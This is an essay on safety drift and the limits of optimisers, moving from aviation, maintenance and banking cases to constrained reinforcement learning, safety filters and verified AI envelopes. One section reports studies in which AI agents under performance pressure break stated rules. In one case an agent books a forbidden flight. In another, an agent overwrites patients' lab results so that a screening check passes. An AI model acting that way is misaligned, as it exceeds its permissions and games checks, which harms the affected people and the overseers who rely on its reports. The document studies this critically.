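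Leveson (2026) argues in *Safety-III* that the idea of things "going right" is too vague to use. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota and pollute its surroundings on the same day, so more success in production does not necessarily mean less harm. Leveson also thinks it is folly to learn only from success, because a long run without losses makes people more confident while the risk stays the same. On this view, variation is a safety problem only when behaviour moves outside safe boundaries, and designers should try to keep the system safe even then.

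Resilience engineers reply that no design is ever complete. Surfing Complexity's blog essay *safe by design* (2020) explains that resilience engineers expect operators to fill the gaps in any design, whereas Leveson thinks that engineers who depend on this have not finished their job. The essay adds that these adaptations usually help, but investigators often notice them only when they contribute to an incident. Hollnagel and colleagues still support prevention, and would keep many existing methods while adding the study of everyday work.

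The two sides are closer in practice than their labels suggest, since Leveson also wants systems that let people be flexible when something unexpected happens. They still disagree about how far an organisation can rely on workers to stay inside a boundary that its designers have not drawn. In Rasmussen's model, people near the safety boundary get much weaker warnings than people who are overworked or losing money, which is a reason for caution.

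Other critics focus on the evidence. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, found no peer-reviewed study showing that Safety-II or its close relatives reduce injuries. Cooper also quotes a description of resilience engineering as "operating as close as possible to the boundaries of failure", which is the opposite of defence in depth. Lawton (2018), in *It Ain’t What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, argues more mildly that poor practice in the name of Safety-I in health care does not justify dismissing its principles.

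Resilience engineers have conceded some of this. In a review of the field's first 20 years in *Resilience Engineering*, Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that health care still needs validated frameworks. They also repeat Dekker's warning against assuming that local adaptations promote safety. In fishing, for example, people defend flexibility as a way of accepting danger. They answer critics by saying that researchers have now turned the theory into practical tools, which health care staff in Norway and Sweden received well. But staff can like a tool that does nothing to reduce injuries, so this does not answer Cooper's complaint. The weak evidence counts against buying a Safety-II programme on the promise of fewer accidents, but it does not refute the narrower claim that people have to adapt to get their work done.

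### Practical drift over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The shootdown killed 26 people, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone, and controllers aboard an AWACS radar aircraft were responsible for both flights.

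Snook developed the idea of practical drift to explain this accident. ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* lists the three dimensions of his model as situational coupling, logics of action, and time. Coupling is how closely units depend on one another, and the logic of action is what guides their work, whether the written rules or the needs of the immediate task. When units seldom depend on one another, each can adapt the rules to its own task without causing trouble, and over time their practices diverge. If events then force the units to rely on one another, each expects the others to follow written rules that they have stopped using.

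Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, describe several local practices that fit this pattern.

| Local practice | Why it made sense | What went wrong between units |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopters entered the zone before fighters had swept it for hostile aircraft | They made frequent trips to an Army headquarters there and had an official exemption | Nobody told the fighter pilots about the exemption |
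| Helicopters stayed on the radio frequency used outside the zone | Their radios lacked the fighters' anti-jamming equipment | Orders told F-15 pilots to switch to a compatible mode for some aircraft, but the list omitted Black Hawks |
| The AWACS controller for traffic outside the zone kept control of helicopters inside it | They usually stayed near the border, so two handovers seemed wasteful | The controller for the zone did not know they were there |
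| The head of an F-16 squadron obtained the helicopters' schedules | F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet them | The overall commander, who flew with that squadron, assumed the F-15 pilots had the schedules too |

These practices seemed safe while the helicopters stayed close to the border. On the day of the accident they flew deep into the zone. The F-15 pilots believed that no friendly helicopters were there, and their electronic checks did not identify the aircraft as friendly. The lead pilot mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and fired without waiting for the approval the rules required. The helicopter pilots had given a warning six months earlier, when they complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often and asked for a way to talk to the fighters, but they got new radios only after the shootdown.

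Leveson and colleagues disagree with Snook about the cause of the missing handover. Snook attributes it to a failed computer terminal, which disrupted communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues point out that controllers normally kept the helicopters instead of handing them over, even when they sat in their usual places next to each other. They also found that nobody had written a procedure for handling helicopters in the zone, so the crews had adapted the practice they used for aeroplanes. An inspector could not have detected this by comparing practice with procedure, because no such procedure existed.

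A supervisor who finds staff departing from a written rule needs to ask who else plans their work around it. If the new practice is better, the supervisor should write it into the procedure and tell those people. Quietly tolerating the departure can be worse than stopping or adopting it, because others keep planning around a rule that staff no longer follow.

### The hindsight objection

Investigators identified more than 130 mistakes behind the shootdown. With that much material, a writer can choose a strict starting point and select only the changes that led toward the accident. Every organisation departs from its procedures somewhere, so a writer can describe any accident as drift. The more favourable label, "resilience", has the same problem, since it is easy to reserve it for adaptations that worked and call the others "drift".

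Accident reports alone cannot show how strongly accepted shortcuts predict accidents, and researchers seldom study organisations that adapted in the same way and had no accident. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 organisations have an accident, and investigators find accepted shortcuts in nine of those 10. If 10% of the other 990 take such shortcuts, 108 organisations take them in total, and each has a 9 in 108 chance of an accident, or about 8%. If 80% of the others take them, the total is 801 and the chance is about 1.1%. That is hardly more than the 1% risk for all organisations, so an inspector who found a shortcut would learn almost nothing about the risk of an accident.

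Dekker similarly criticises accident investigators, who can easily spot the holes in an organisation's defences after an accident. He argues that people inside the organisation did not see those holes because each step was so close to the previous norm. This is plausible, but an account in which nobody could have noticed the drift at the time is also very hard to disprove.

The objection is a good reason to distrust accounts of drift written after an accident, but it does not mean that drift is imaginary. Managers in the shuttle programme had recorded their successive decisions to accept damage before either accident. A charge of drift should therefore rest on evidence that someone could have gathered without knowing the outcome.

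### Five tests

Five questions can help to separate drift from learning before an accident:

1. Can someone predict what the change will do? People who suspect drift should name a measurement that they expect to get worse, and by when. People who defend the change should say what result would make them reverse it.
2. What happened in comparable places that had no accident? If most of them made the same change and their safety measurements held steady, the case for calling it drift is weaker.
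3. Did new safety information prompt the change, or did pressure? Both are often present, so it helps to ask whether anyone would have approved the change without the information.
4. Can people reverse it in time? A controller can return to the full wording on the next call, but a saw operator may get no warning before the injury.
5. Does it use up another party's margin? The AWACS crews saved themselves two handovers, and the people in the helicopters bore the added risk.

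No single answer settles whether a change is harmful drift or useful adaptation. A supervisor can usually start on four of the five questions with the organisation's own records, but an outside researcher may have to make the comparison. The same questions apply to an AI company that relaxes its safety policy.

### The tests applied to a maintenance interval

Alaska Airlines lengthened the interval for a second safeguard on the jackscrew, as it did for greasing. Mechanics periodically measured the play between the screw and its nut to see how far the thread had worn. The manufacturer had recommended this check every 3,600 flight hours, after early reports that threads were wearing much faster than predicted. According to Dekker, the airline's interval was 2,500 hours before 1985, then rose to 5,000 hours, to about 6,400 by 1988 and to about 9,550 in 1996. The regulator agreed to the changes.

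The airline had some reason for the first extension, because it had been checking more often than the manufacturer advised. But the interval went well past 3,600 hours. Dekker's account links the later extensions to changes in the schedule for major maintenance visits, and the early evidence about wear was a reason to check more often. On the third test, the later extensions look much more like a response to pressure than a result of learning.

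The new interval did imply a prediction about the rate of wear. The permitted play was between 0.003 and 0.040 inches, so an assembly could wear by at most 0.037 inches before exceeding the limit. To stay within the limit for 3,600 hours, it could wear by about 0.010 inches per 1,000 hours, but to last 9,550 hours, it could wear by no more than 0.004 inches per 1,000 hours. Mechanics were already taking measurements that could have tested this, but nobody required them to record the results. Without records, nobody could usefully compare aircraft either. Even with records, the comparison would have been difficult, because the checks gave widely varying results and the airline used a single home-made fixture that did not match the manufacturer's specifications.

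The airline could shorten the interval again at any time, but this would not restore a worn thread, and longer gaps between checks gave it fewer chances to find one. In 1997, mechanics measured exactly 0.040 inches of play on the aircraft that later crashed. The rules allowed it to keep flying with that much play. After a second measurement found less play, the airline returned the aircraft to service without replacing the parts, and did not check the play again before the crash.

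The extension also used up margin that the greasing schedule had provided. At the manufacturer's original intervals, mechanics would have greased the assembly ten to twelve times between checks. By 1996, they would grease it fewer than four times, so each missed or poor greasing mattered more and could go undetected for longer. The people who extended either interval were relying more on the other safeguard, which was also getting weaker.

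Knowing that the aircraft crashed makes it easier to choose the right facts for this example. A fairer test would apply the same questions to many maintenance intervals, including those that airlines extended safely. Still, the argument against the 1996 extension doesn't depend on knowing about the crash. The airline could have gone back to checking at least every 3,600 hours, recorded each measurement, and extended the interval only if the measurements showed that the threads were wearing slowly enough.

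## Where an optimiser settles inside a verified envelope

The rules let Alaska Airlines keep flying an aircraft with a jackscrew exactly at its wear limit. Software that optimises within a fixed limit often ends up at the limit too, because if breaking it would score higher, the best permitted result is usually right at the edge. Enforcing the limit stops the software from crossing it but doesn't keep the software further back. Whether this is dangerous depends on how accurately the designers have set the limit and on what happens if the system strays slightly over it.

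### Why the best permitted policy uses the whole budget

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The software learns a policy, which assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation. To account for safety, designers can attach a cost to unwanted events and look for the policy with the highest expected reward, J_r, among those whose expected cost, J_c, is no more than a budget d.

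*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for cases where at least one policy respects the budget, but every policy that would be best without a budget breaks it. In these cases, every best policy under the budget uses all of it, so J_c = d. Engineers call such a limit an active constraint.

The proof starts from a record of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. If you average the records of two policies in any proportion, the result is the record of a third policy. Reward and cost are weighted sums over the record, so they average in the same proportion.

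Now suppose that A, a best permitted policy, costs less than d, and let B be a best policy without the budget. B has a higher reward than A, because we assumed that no best policy without the budget stays within it. Mixing a small share λ of B into A raises the reward to (1 − λ)J_r(A) + λJ_r(B), and the cost stays within the budget as long as λ is no more than (d − J_c(A)) / (J_c(B) − J_c(A)). The mixture is then a permitted policy with a higher reward than A, which contradicts the assumption that A is a best permitted policy.

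Suppose a cautious policy for a warehouse vehicle makes 40 deliveries a shift and brings the vehicle too close to workers for a total of 2 seconds. A fast policy makes 100 deliveries but brings it too close for 12 seconds. If the vehicle uses the fast policy on a share λ of its shifts, it averages 40 + 60λ deliveries and 2 + 10λ seconds too close to workers per shift. If the limit is an average of 5 seconds, the mixture with the most deliveries has λ = 0.3 and averages 58. A mixture with λ = 0.2 averages 4 seconds and 52 deliveries. Each second added to the limit would allow six more deliveries per shift. This rate is the limit's shadow price, and it gives managers a reason to loosen the limit.

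The example also shows a weakness in limits on expected cost. The vehicle meets its budget on average but spends 12 seconds too close to people on 30% of its shifts. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) warn that such a limit can still permit rare but catastrophic failures.

The theorem does not apply when the best unrestricted policy is already safe. A vehicle that carries glass might perform best at walking pace, well inside any reasonable speed limit. The theorem also assumes that the designer can choose from every possible policy in a finite problem. A neural network that can represent only some of those policies may do best short of the limit.

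### What learning algorithms do in practice

Even if the best policy lies at the limit, a learning algorithm may not find it. Fan and colleagues designed their algorithm to aim for the limit. One part of each update raises the reward while leaving the cost roughly unchanged, and another moves the cost toward d from whichever side it is on. If the current policy is safer than the limit requires, the update therefore pushes it to use the spare budget.

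Fan and colleagues tested the algorithm on one simulated navigation task. It earned the highest reward and kept its cost near the limit, while two earlier methods, CRPO and ESPO, settled well below the limit. They caution that this does not establish a general ranking, and their convergence proof covers an idealised version of the algorithm, not the one they ran.

Even so, the experiment should worry anyone who relies on the margin an optimiser happens to leave. No one had chosen the size of the margin the older methods left, and a better algorithm removed most of it without any change to the limit. Fan and colleagues treat the remaining distance to the limit as a shortfall, because under certain conditions the algorithm could convert it into reward, but a safety engineer might have been counting on it.

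Other algorithms overshoot the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) compared several methods on simulated robots that had to run fast without exceeding a cost limit of 25. On two of the robots, the methods FOCOPS and PCPO earned more reward than the paper's own method but struggled to find a policy that respected the limit. In other simulated tasks, most of the algorithms oscillated near the limit and struggled to stay consistently safe. The paper's method includes a setting that rewards the software for staying within the limit. With this setting cut from 0.5 to 0.1, the robots earned more reward but frequently broke the limit.

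These algorithms learn to respect a limit because crossing it incurs a penalty, but the penalty does not block a crossing. A safety filter checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any action that would lead to a failure. Oh and colleagues prove that, if the filter prevents every failure and never intervenes unnecessarily, software can learn to achieve as much long-run reward as the best policy that never fails.

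They tried two imperfect substitutes on a simulated car, with five training runs for each of two tasks. One filter simulated what would happen if the car took the proposed action and then followed a fallback policy, and it allowed no violations. The other relied on a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe, and it allowed some violations, though fewer than either of two unfiltered methods. Both filters matched or beat the unfiltered methods on reward.

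This is good evidence that enforcing safety need not make a system perform badly. But Oh and colleagues recommend the most permissive filter available, and their theorem depends on a filter that leaves no margin. A designer who makes the filter stricter, to allow for mistakes in the world model, may have to give up some reward.

### Cooling a data centre within limits

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an early commercial example, a system that controlled cooling in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. It then chose the actions that would use the least energy while satisfying a set of safety constraints. A local controller checked the instructions against its own constraints, and human operators could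 take over at any time. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to about 30%.

The system found ways of working that surprised the operators. In winter, for instance, it used the weather to produce colder water than usual. Gamble and Gao had deliberately confined it to a narrower operating range than they could have, which reduced the energy savings, and they planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The case shows that an optimiser can improve steadily inside enforced limits. It does not show where the system settled, because they did not report how close to its limits it usually ran.

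*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted an earlier claim of a 40% saving at Google because it lacked peer review and others could not reproduce it. That claim was for a system that only gave recommendations. The paper also cites savings of 14–21% from reinforcement learning in a working data centre in 2025. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source establishes that it was.

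The survey relies instead on live trials that Luo and colleagues ran in two commercial buildings in 2022. Their controller allowed an action only if μ + ασ ≤ u, where μ is the predicted value of the constrained quantity, σ is the prediction's uncertainty, u is the limit, and α sets how much margin to leave. If no action qualified, the controller returned the plant to the building's ordinary control rules.

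### What carries over from human drift

Reinforcement learning resembles the search in Rasmussen's model of human work. The algorithm tries different actions, and the reward determines which become more likely. The reward therefore acts as the gradient, pushing the system toward the limit whenever actions beyond it would earn more reward.

Rasmussen lists workload, cost, the risk of failure and even the joy of exploration among the things that guide people when their instructions leave them a choice, but an optimiser responds only to what its designers put in the reward and the constraints. If they left out the risk of being close to the limit, a state one centimetre inside it counts the same as a state ten metres inside.

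A safety filter is not subject to the fatigue and forgetting that affect human operators. It applies the same inequality at the end of a night shift as at the start, whether or not anyone remembers why the rule exists. But an optimiser also lacks the fear that can make people more careful. A driver may slow down for a while after a near miss, but nothing makes an optimiser do so unless its objective penalises near misses.

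An enforced limit does not creep outward after uneventful crossings, as an organisation's marginal boundary can. However, an optimiser may reach its limit during training, before the system enters use, whereas Alaska Airlines lengthened its greasing interval over many years. The system's operating records would then show no drift, because it was at the limit from the first day. An inspector who looks only for gradual movement would miss this, but could catch it by also checking how far from the limit the system started.

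### When working at the limit is safe

Working at a limit is fairly harmless if the limit is accurate and small excursions do little damage. A cooling system that lets a room get half a degree too warm can usually correct the mistake, but a vehicle cannot correct one that leaves it half a metre short of the distance it needs to stop.

Prediction errors make the position of the limit uncertain. Suppose a world model's errors follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. If an optimiser uses all the room the model allows, the true value will exceed the limit half the time. A margin of one standard deviation reduces this to 16% of the time, and a margin of three reduces it to 0.13%. The warehouse vehicle described earlier had to stay 5 metres from a person when travelling at 4 metres per second. If the error in that distance has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, a margin of three standard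 deviations raises the requirement to 5.6 metres.

A 0.13% risk per stop adds up over many stops. If the errors are independent, a vehicle that stops 1,000 times has about a 74% chance of exceeding the limit at least once.

Searching through many options creates a similar problem. Suppose an optimiser considers 1,000 actions that are all just over the limit, with independent prediction errors. There is again about a 74% chance that at least one of them looks safe by a margin of three standard deviations. If that action also has a high predicted reward, the optimiser will choose it. Gamble and Gao's system had billions of possible actions. Errors for similar actions are usually related, so the effective number of independent errors is much smaller than the number of actions. But a large search still tends to select actions for which the model's predictions are too optimistic. Engineers should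 therefore measure the model's errors on the actions the optimiser selects, as well as in ordinary operation.

Engineers can also set the margin without assuming a normal distribution. Conformal prediction bases it on errors the model has already made. In the simplest form, with 99 test errors and a tolerated failure rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. A new prediction then has at least a 95% chance of being within that margin of the truth, provided that new errors resemble the old ones. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) combines these margins with a calculation of every state the system could reach, to check that all of them are safe. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and covers only a set number of steps into the future.

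That assumption fails when a factor outside the model changes. With dust on the warehouse floor, as in the earlier example, the vehicle needs 6 metres just to stop. A vehicle that had allowed 5.6 metres, including its margin of three standard deviations, would hit the person at about 1.3 metres per second. A human driver who kept 8 metres away out of habit would stop with 2 metres to spare. Nothing in the model justifies the extra distance, so an optimiser would remove it, even though it happened to protect against the dust.

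### States from which there is no way back

A system can also be inside the limit now but certain to break it later. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, with no room to steer around it. If the brakes can decelerate it at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If it is still moving at that speed 20 metres from the wall, a check for collisions would find no violation, but the car will hit the wall at about 9 metres per second even if the driver brakes fully.

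Oh and colleagues call such situations "no-win scenarios", and their definition of safety excludes these states along with the failures themselves. The safe set is then the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, and a perfect filter keeps the system inside it. Excluding no-win scenarios is especially important for an optimiser, because software rewarded for speed would use every metre that a simple collision check allowed, whereas a cautious driver would probably brake early anyway.

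The simulated car in the experiments is safe once it has stopped, so the filter could approve an action after confirming that the car would still be able to stop in time. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, so its designers have to find another condition that it can always reach and safely maintain.

### Rasmussen's case against large margins

Rasmussen argued that working close to a known boundary may be safer than requiring an excessive margin, because people under pressure are likely to erode the margin in unpredictable ways. A visible boundary may also make the work more efficient, since people can use more of the available room. He also wanted people to have a chance to learn how to cope near the boundary.

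His argument about erosion is persuasive for a margin that depends on people's restraint, but weaker for one that software enforces. If designers set the enforced limit three standard deviations inside the calculated boundary, the optimiser will use all the room up to that limit but cannot go past it. The margin lasts until somebody changes the limit. So a designer who wants a margin should build it into the limit rather than count on the optimiser to stop short of it.

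Rasmussen's argument also requires people to know where the boundary is. In 1997 he thought that risk analysts could identify the conditions for safe operation in tightly coupled systems such as power and process plants, but that doing so for less structured work was still a research problem. He also observed that most of the recent major accidents in large industrial systems seemed to have happened when companies under competitive pressure ran them outside the conditions that the safety analysis had assumed. Knowing the limit precisely is therefore a poor reason to reduce the margin unless someone is checking that those assumptions still hold.

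His point about learning to cope raises a difficulty for filtered software. A system that trains behind a perfect filter gets plenty of practice near the boundary but never practises recovering after crossing it. If the filter's world model is wrong, the software may face a situation the filter always kept out of its training. Designers can deal with this by training and testing a separate recovery controller in simulation, where crossings do no harm.

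### When the limit is only an instruction

Many AI agents that work with files, websites and other software have no filter of this kind for some of their limits, only written instructions that they may be able to break, such as a rule against disclosing patient data. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 40 simulated work tasks in which breaking a rule could help an agent meet a performance target. The researchers deliberately left gaps in the enforcement of some rules. The share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25% for most models.

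In half of the runs, the prompt stressed how much the target mattered without ordering the agent to reach it, but this softer wording did not reliably help. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview broke the rules in 45.0% of those runs, compared with 42.5% when the prompt demanded the result. Claude broke no rules in 80 runs, but these came from only 40 scenarios, so the result is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 8.8% across such scenarios. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and Li and colleagues say their results do not estimate how often violations happen in real use. The results do show that one model can always follow an instruction that another breaks most of the time in the same environment.

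An incentive to do well does not always produce violations. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, agents that simply tried to maximise their net income showed no misconduct. None traded with the rival roaster or messaged it. The risk of violations seems greater when an agent cannot reach its goal within the rules.

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, created conflicts of this kind. In one, an agent had to get a user to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without booking a flight, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. After checking the alternatives, the agent decided to book a flight "as an exception". When the researchers removed the urgency from the request, the agent refused.

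Across Jiang and Tang's tests, GPT-4o, an older model, followed 71% of the safety rules under low pressure but only 55% under high pressure. Its task success rate rose from 61% to 69%, partly because they counted a task as successful even if the agent broke a rule to complete it. Stating the rules prominently and repeatedly did not help, as compliance under high pressure was 51%. A verifier that audited each plan before the agent carried it out brought an improvement of only 3.2% in preliminary tests. An added check turns an instruction into an enforced limit only if it reliably catches and blocks violations.

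Even a correctly working check can fail to protect people if the agent controls what it measures. One of Li and colleagues' tasks required an agent to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial. A screening script accepted only patients with a lab result of 10.0 or less, which 30 of the 55 patients had. The other 25 all had results of 10.5. MiniMax M2.7 treated these as probable data-entry errors, without evidence, and overwrote them with values from 5.1 to 7.5. The script's limit had not changed, but it no longer protected the patients. Rasmussen noted more generally that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. Designers of a verified envelope therefore have to prevent the optimiser from changing the measurements as well as the limit.

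## Controlling who may redraw the envelope

A working filter stops an optimiser from crossing its limit, but the system's owners can still move the limit or change how they measure the distance to it. Enforcement therefore does not prevent drift in the limit's definition, where the envelope grows while the system stays inside it.

### What one more degree is worth

Suppose a chemical plant earns an extra £2,000 a day for each degree hotter it runs its reactor, up to 200°C, where the product starts to spoil. If the safety limit is 180°C, the most profitable permitted temperature is 180°C, and the limit's shadow price is £2,000 a day per degree. In general, the shadow price is the slope d*V*/d*L*, where *V*(*L*) is the highest profit available under a limit *L*. If the limit were above 200°C, the shadow price would be zero, because the plant would have no reason to run that hot.

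Running the reactor at 185°C instead of 180°C is worth an extra £3.5 million over a year of 350 working days. If operators could raise the temperature themselves, they might do so without asking anyone. Once software holds it at 180°C, only someone who can change that limit can get the extra money. The plant's accountants can calculate the gain in advance, and it is available again every year, whoever is in charge.

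The cost of the change is much harder to see than the benefit. Suppose the extra five degrees raise the yearly chance of an explosion from 0.1% to 1%, and an explosion would cost £500 million. The added risk then costs an average of £4.5 million a year, which is more than the £3.5 million a year the change earns. But the plant still has about a 90% chance of running for ten years without an explosion and earning an extra £35 million, and its owners might never find out that the risk had risen.

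Shadow prices also show whoever guards the limits where to expect pressure to relax them. A limit with a shadow price of zero needs little protection for now. If the shadow price is high, engineers may be able to lower it, for example with a catalyst that gives the same output at a lower temperature.

### How JPMorgan halved its measured risk

People can get back under a limit by changing the measurement, as in the "London Whale" case at the bank JPMorgan Chase. In 2012, traders in the London branch of its Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that work somewhat like insurance against borrowers failing to pay. The office had a $95 million limit on its value at risk (VaR), a daily loss that it should exceed on only about five days in 100. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the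 office broke this limit on 16 January 2012 and pushed the bank over its bank-wide limit of $125 million for four days.

On 23 January, the bank's chief executive and chief risk officer raised the bank-wide limit to $140 million until the end of the month. Managers expected a new VaR model to be ready by then. The bank approved the model on 30 January, and it cut the office's measured VaR from $132 million to $66 million for the same positions. The traders then took larger positions under the limit. Their portfolio grew from a face value of $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March, yet the office did not break its VaR limit again. On 10 May, the bank revoked the new model and went back to the old one.

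The traders' side had a reasonable argument for a new model. Patrick Hagan, the analyst who designed it, pointed out that the bank had had no daily loss above its VaR in the previous year. If the old model were accurate and days were independent, the chance of 250 days in a row without such a loss would be about three in a million, so the old model probably overstated the risk of an ordinary day. This was a reason to replace the model, but it didn't justify keeping the old limit when the new model came in.

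When a new model gives half the reading for the same positions, a $95 million limit allows as much risk as a $190 million limit did under the old model. To keep the limit equally strict, the bank would have had to lower it to about $47.5 million. It considered $70 million but kept the limit at $95 million. Even $70 million would have been too loose, because on 6 April the new model gave a VaR of $68 million for a portfolio that the old model put at $192 million.

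The model also had plain faults. Hagan had never designed a VaR model and felt rushed by his supervisor, who oversaw the trading. He had to enter data into spreadsheets by hand, and a calculation error probably halved the measured volatility. The bank's reviewers found operational problems and asked for action plans, but approved the model before anyone had carried out the plans.

The traders' emails show why changing a model was more attractive than selling. In December 2011, Hagan's supervisor listed ways to cut the office's risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold, by $13 billion. Model changes accounted for $7 billion of this, and reducing the portfolio for only $2 billion. The office also had a VaR limit, and in late January a risk officer estimated that each extra $1 billion of one type of contract added about $1 million to VaR.

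When another measure projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year, a risk manager dismissed it as "garbage". Hagan then proposed dividing the office's positions between two categories with different capital rules, in whatever way minimized the total capital required. A colleague advised him not to put such things in an email. The bank eventually let him choose the initial split, provided each trade then stayed in its category.

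### What holds a limit in place

The VaR limit had worked until the bank changed the model. Bruno Iksil, the trader who ran the strategy, later wrote that the need to reduce VaR was one of the things that had kept him from buying as much as he wanted. The bank's deputy head of risk told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that managers sometimes ordered people who had broken a limit to get back under it. So the bank could have decided in January to enforce the limit instead.

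A fixed limit works only if someone enforces it. The office also had a $5 million limit on its losses from a small rise in the cost of insuring debt, which stayed the same from August 2008 until May 2012. Staff suggested raising it, and the bank did not agree. But nobody made the traders reduce their positions, and by mid-April they were exceeding this kind of limit by more than 1,000%.

Software can solve that enforcement problem. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites a US military research programme in which formally verified software, including an operating system kernel called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that verified software can enforce a limit against attackers. It is weaker evidence that the limit will survive pressure from owners, who can rewrite it.

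Rivals may guard a limit better than the organization that set it does. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that countries could ratify several nuclear treaties largely because each side could check that the others were not diverting nuclear activities to military use. Each party to such a treaty has a strong reason to object if another tries to loosen the terms. An AI company that writes its own specification has no outside party with a similar reason to object unless someone creates one.

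A separate organisation may not be independent enough to play that part. In his study of tanker and ferry accidents, Rasmussen found that shipowners influenced the classification societies, which set and check technical standards for ships. The owners and societies then cooperated and did not keep legislators properly informed. Competition in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s also neutralised insurers and national authorities, which might otherwise have resisted.

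Pressure can also move to a quantity that has no set limit. Rasmussen gives the example of anti-lock brakes. If better brakes raise a car's deceleration from 6 to 7 metres per second squared, the driver can go 8% faster and still stop in the same distance, but a crash in which the driver never brakes would involve 17% more energy. Anyone who checked only the braking distance would miss this increase in danger.

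### What people can edit while every proof still passes

Someone can loosen the specification, the world model, the assumed operating conditions or the accepted probability of failure, run the verifier again and get a valid certificate. The table applies one change of each kind, in that order, to the warehouse vehicle from earlier sections, which travels at 4 metres per second. The starting proof covers dusty floors, requires a 1-metre gap and includes a margin of three standard deviations.

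| What changes | The edit | A reason someone might give | Distance the vehicle must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | None | None | 7.6 metres |
| Operating conditions | Leave out dusty floors, which raises assumed braking from 2 to 4 metres per second squared | A contractor now sweeps every night | 5.6 metres |
| World model | Raise assumed braking from 4 to 5 metres per second squared | The new tyres did well in tests | 5.2 metres |
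| Specification | Reduce the required gap from 1 metre to 0.5 | Staff are used to the vehicles | 4.7 metres |
| Accepted probability of failure | Reduce the margin from three standard deviations to two | No vehicle has hit anyone | 4.5 metres |

The verifier would approve every version, and software would enforce each one perfectly. But if the contractor missed a night and dust built up again, a vehicle that started to react at 4.5 metres would hit the person at about 2.4 metres per second.

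Operating conditions are probably the easiest of the four to loosen, because people often write them down without enforcing them. Dobbe discusses a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road. Tesla stressed that drivers had to stay engaged with their hands on the wheel, but federal investigators found that the car's design let drivers disengage for long periods and use the system against the company's guidance. Rasmussen thought that once people accept a predicted risk, managers have to maintain the conditions the prediction assumed. On that view, somebody has to check the floors if a proof assumes they are clean.

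Small edits to a probability can also have large effects. Dalrymple and colleagues state that if a world model has at most an *ε* chance of error at each step, a policy that the verifier has proved safe over *n* steps is actually safe with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. For 10,000 steps and an *ε* of one in 10,000, this guarantees only 37%. Revising *ε* to one in a million raises the guarantee to 99%, although the system has not changed. JPMorgan's new model lowered the bank's measured risk in a similar way.

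### Who writes and checks the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. Above some level of risk or capability, the developer would have to show that its system meets that standard and state its assumptions, so that regulators and the public could challenge them. Engineers might write the whole specification by hand for a simple system, but for a more complicated one, AI might write the parts and people would audit them all.

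One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, an accurate enough model must be possible. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

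That last reply is persuasive, and it matters for controlling changes because people can compare two written versions of an assumption. But someone has to make the comparison. JPMorgan sent its regulator notices about the new VaR model in January 2012, and the regulator did not ask how the office had halved its measured risk overnight. Dobbe's objection that technical choices alone cannot make an AI system safe therefore still stands.

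The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Dalrymple led the programme at first and is now its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann has taken over as director. The original hope was to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", which would release an AI's output only after verifying it. By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on this less likely.

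ARIA also cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand. Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that many of the capabilities the strand was meant to develop would probably arrive soon without it. The agency moved £18 million of its funding into tools for modelling and verification, which it plans to apply first to cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its tools should make specifications easier to inspect, but they will not give anyone the power to refuse a change.

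Some of the tools are for auditing, because Ammann expects AI agents to produce proofs much faster than people can read them. A small, trusted proof checker can do most of the checking, but it cannot determine whether the specification is the right one, so trust in the result depends mainly on the specifications and assumptions.

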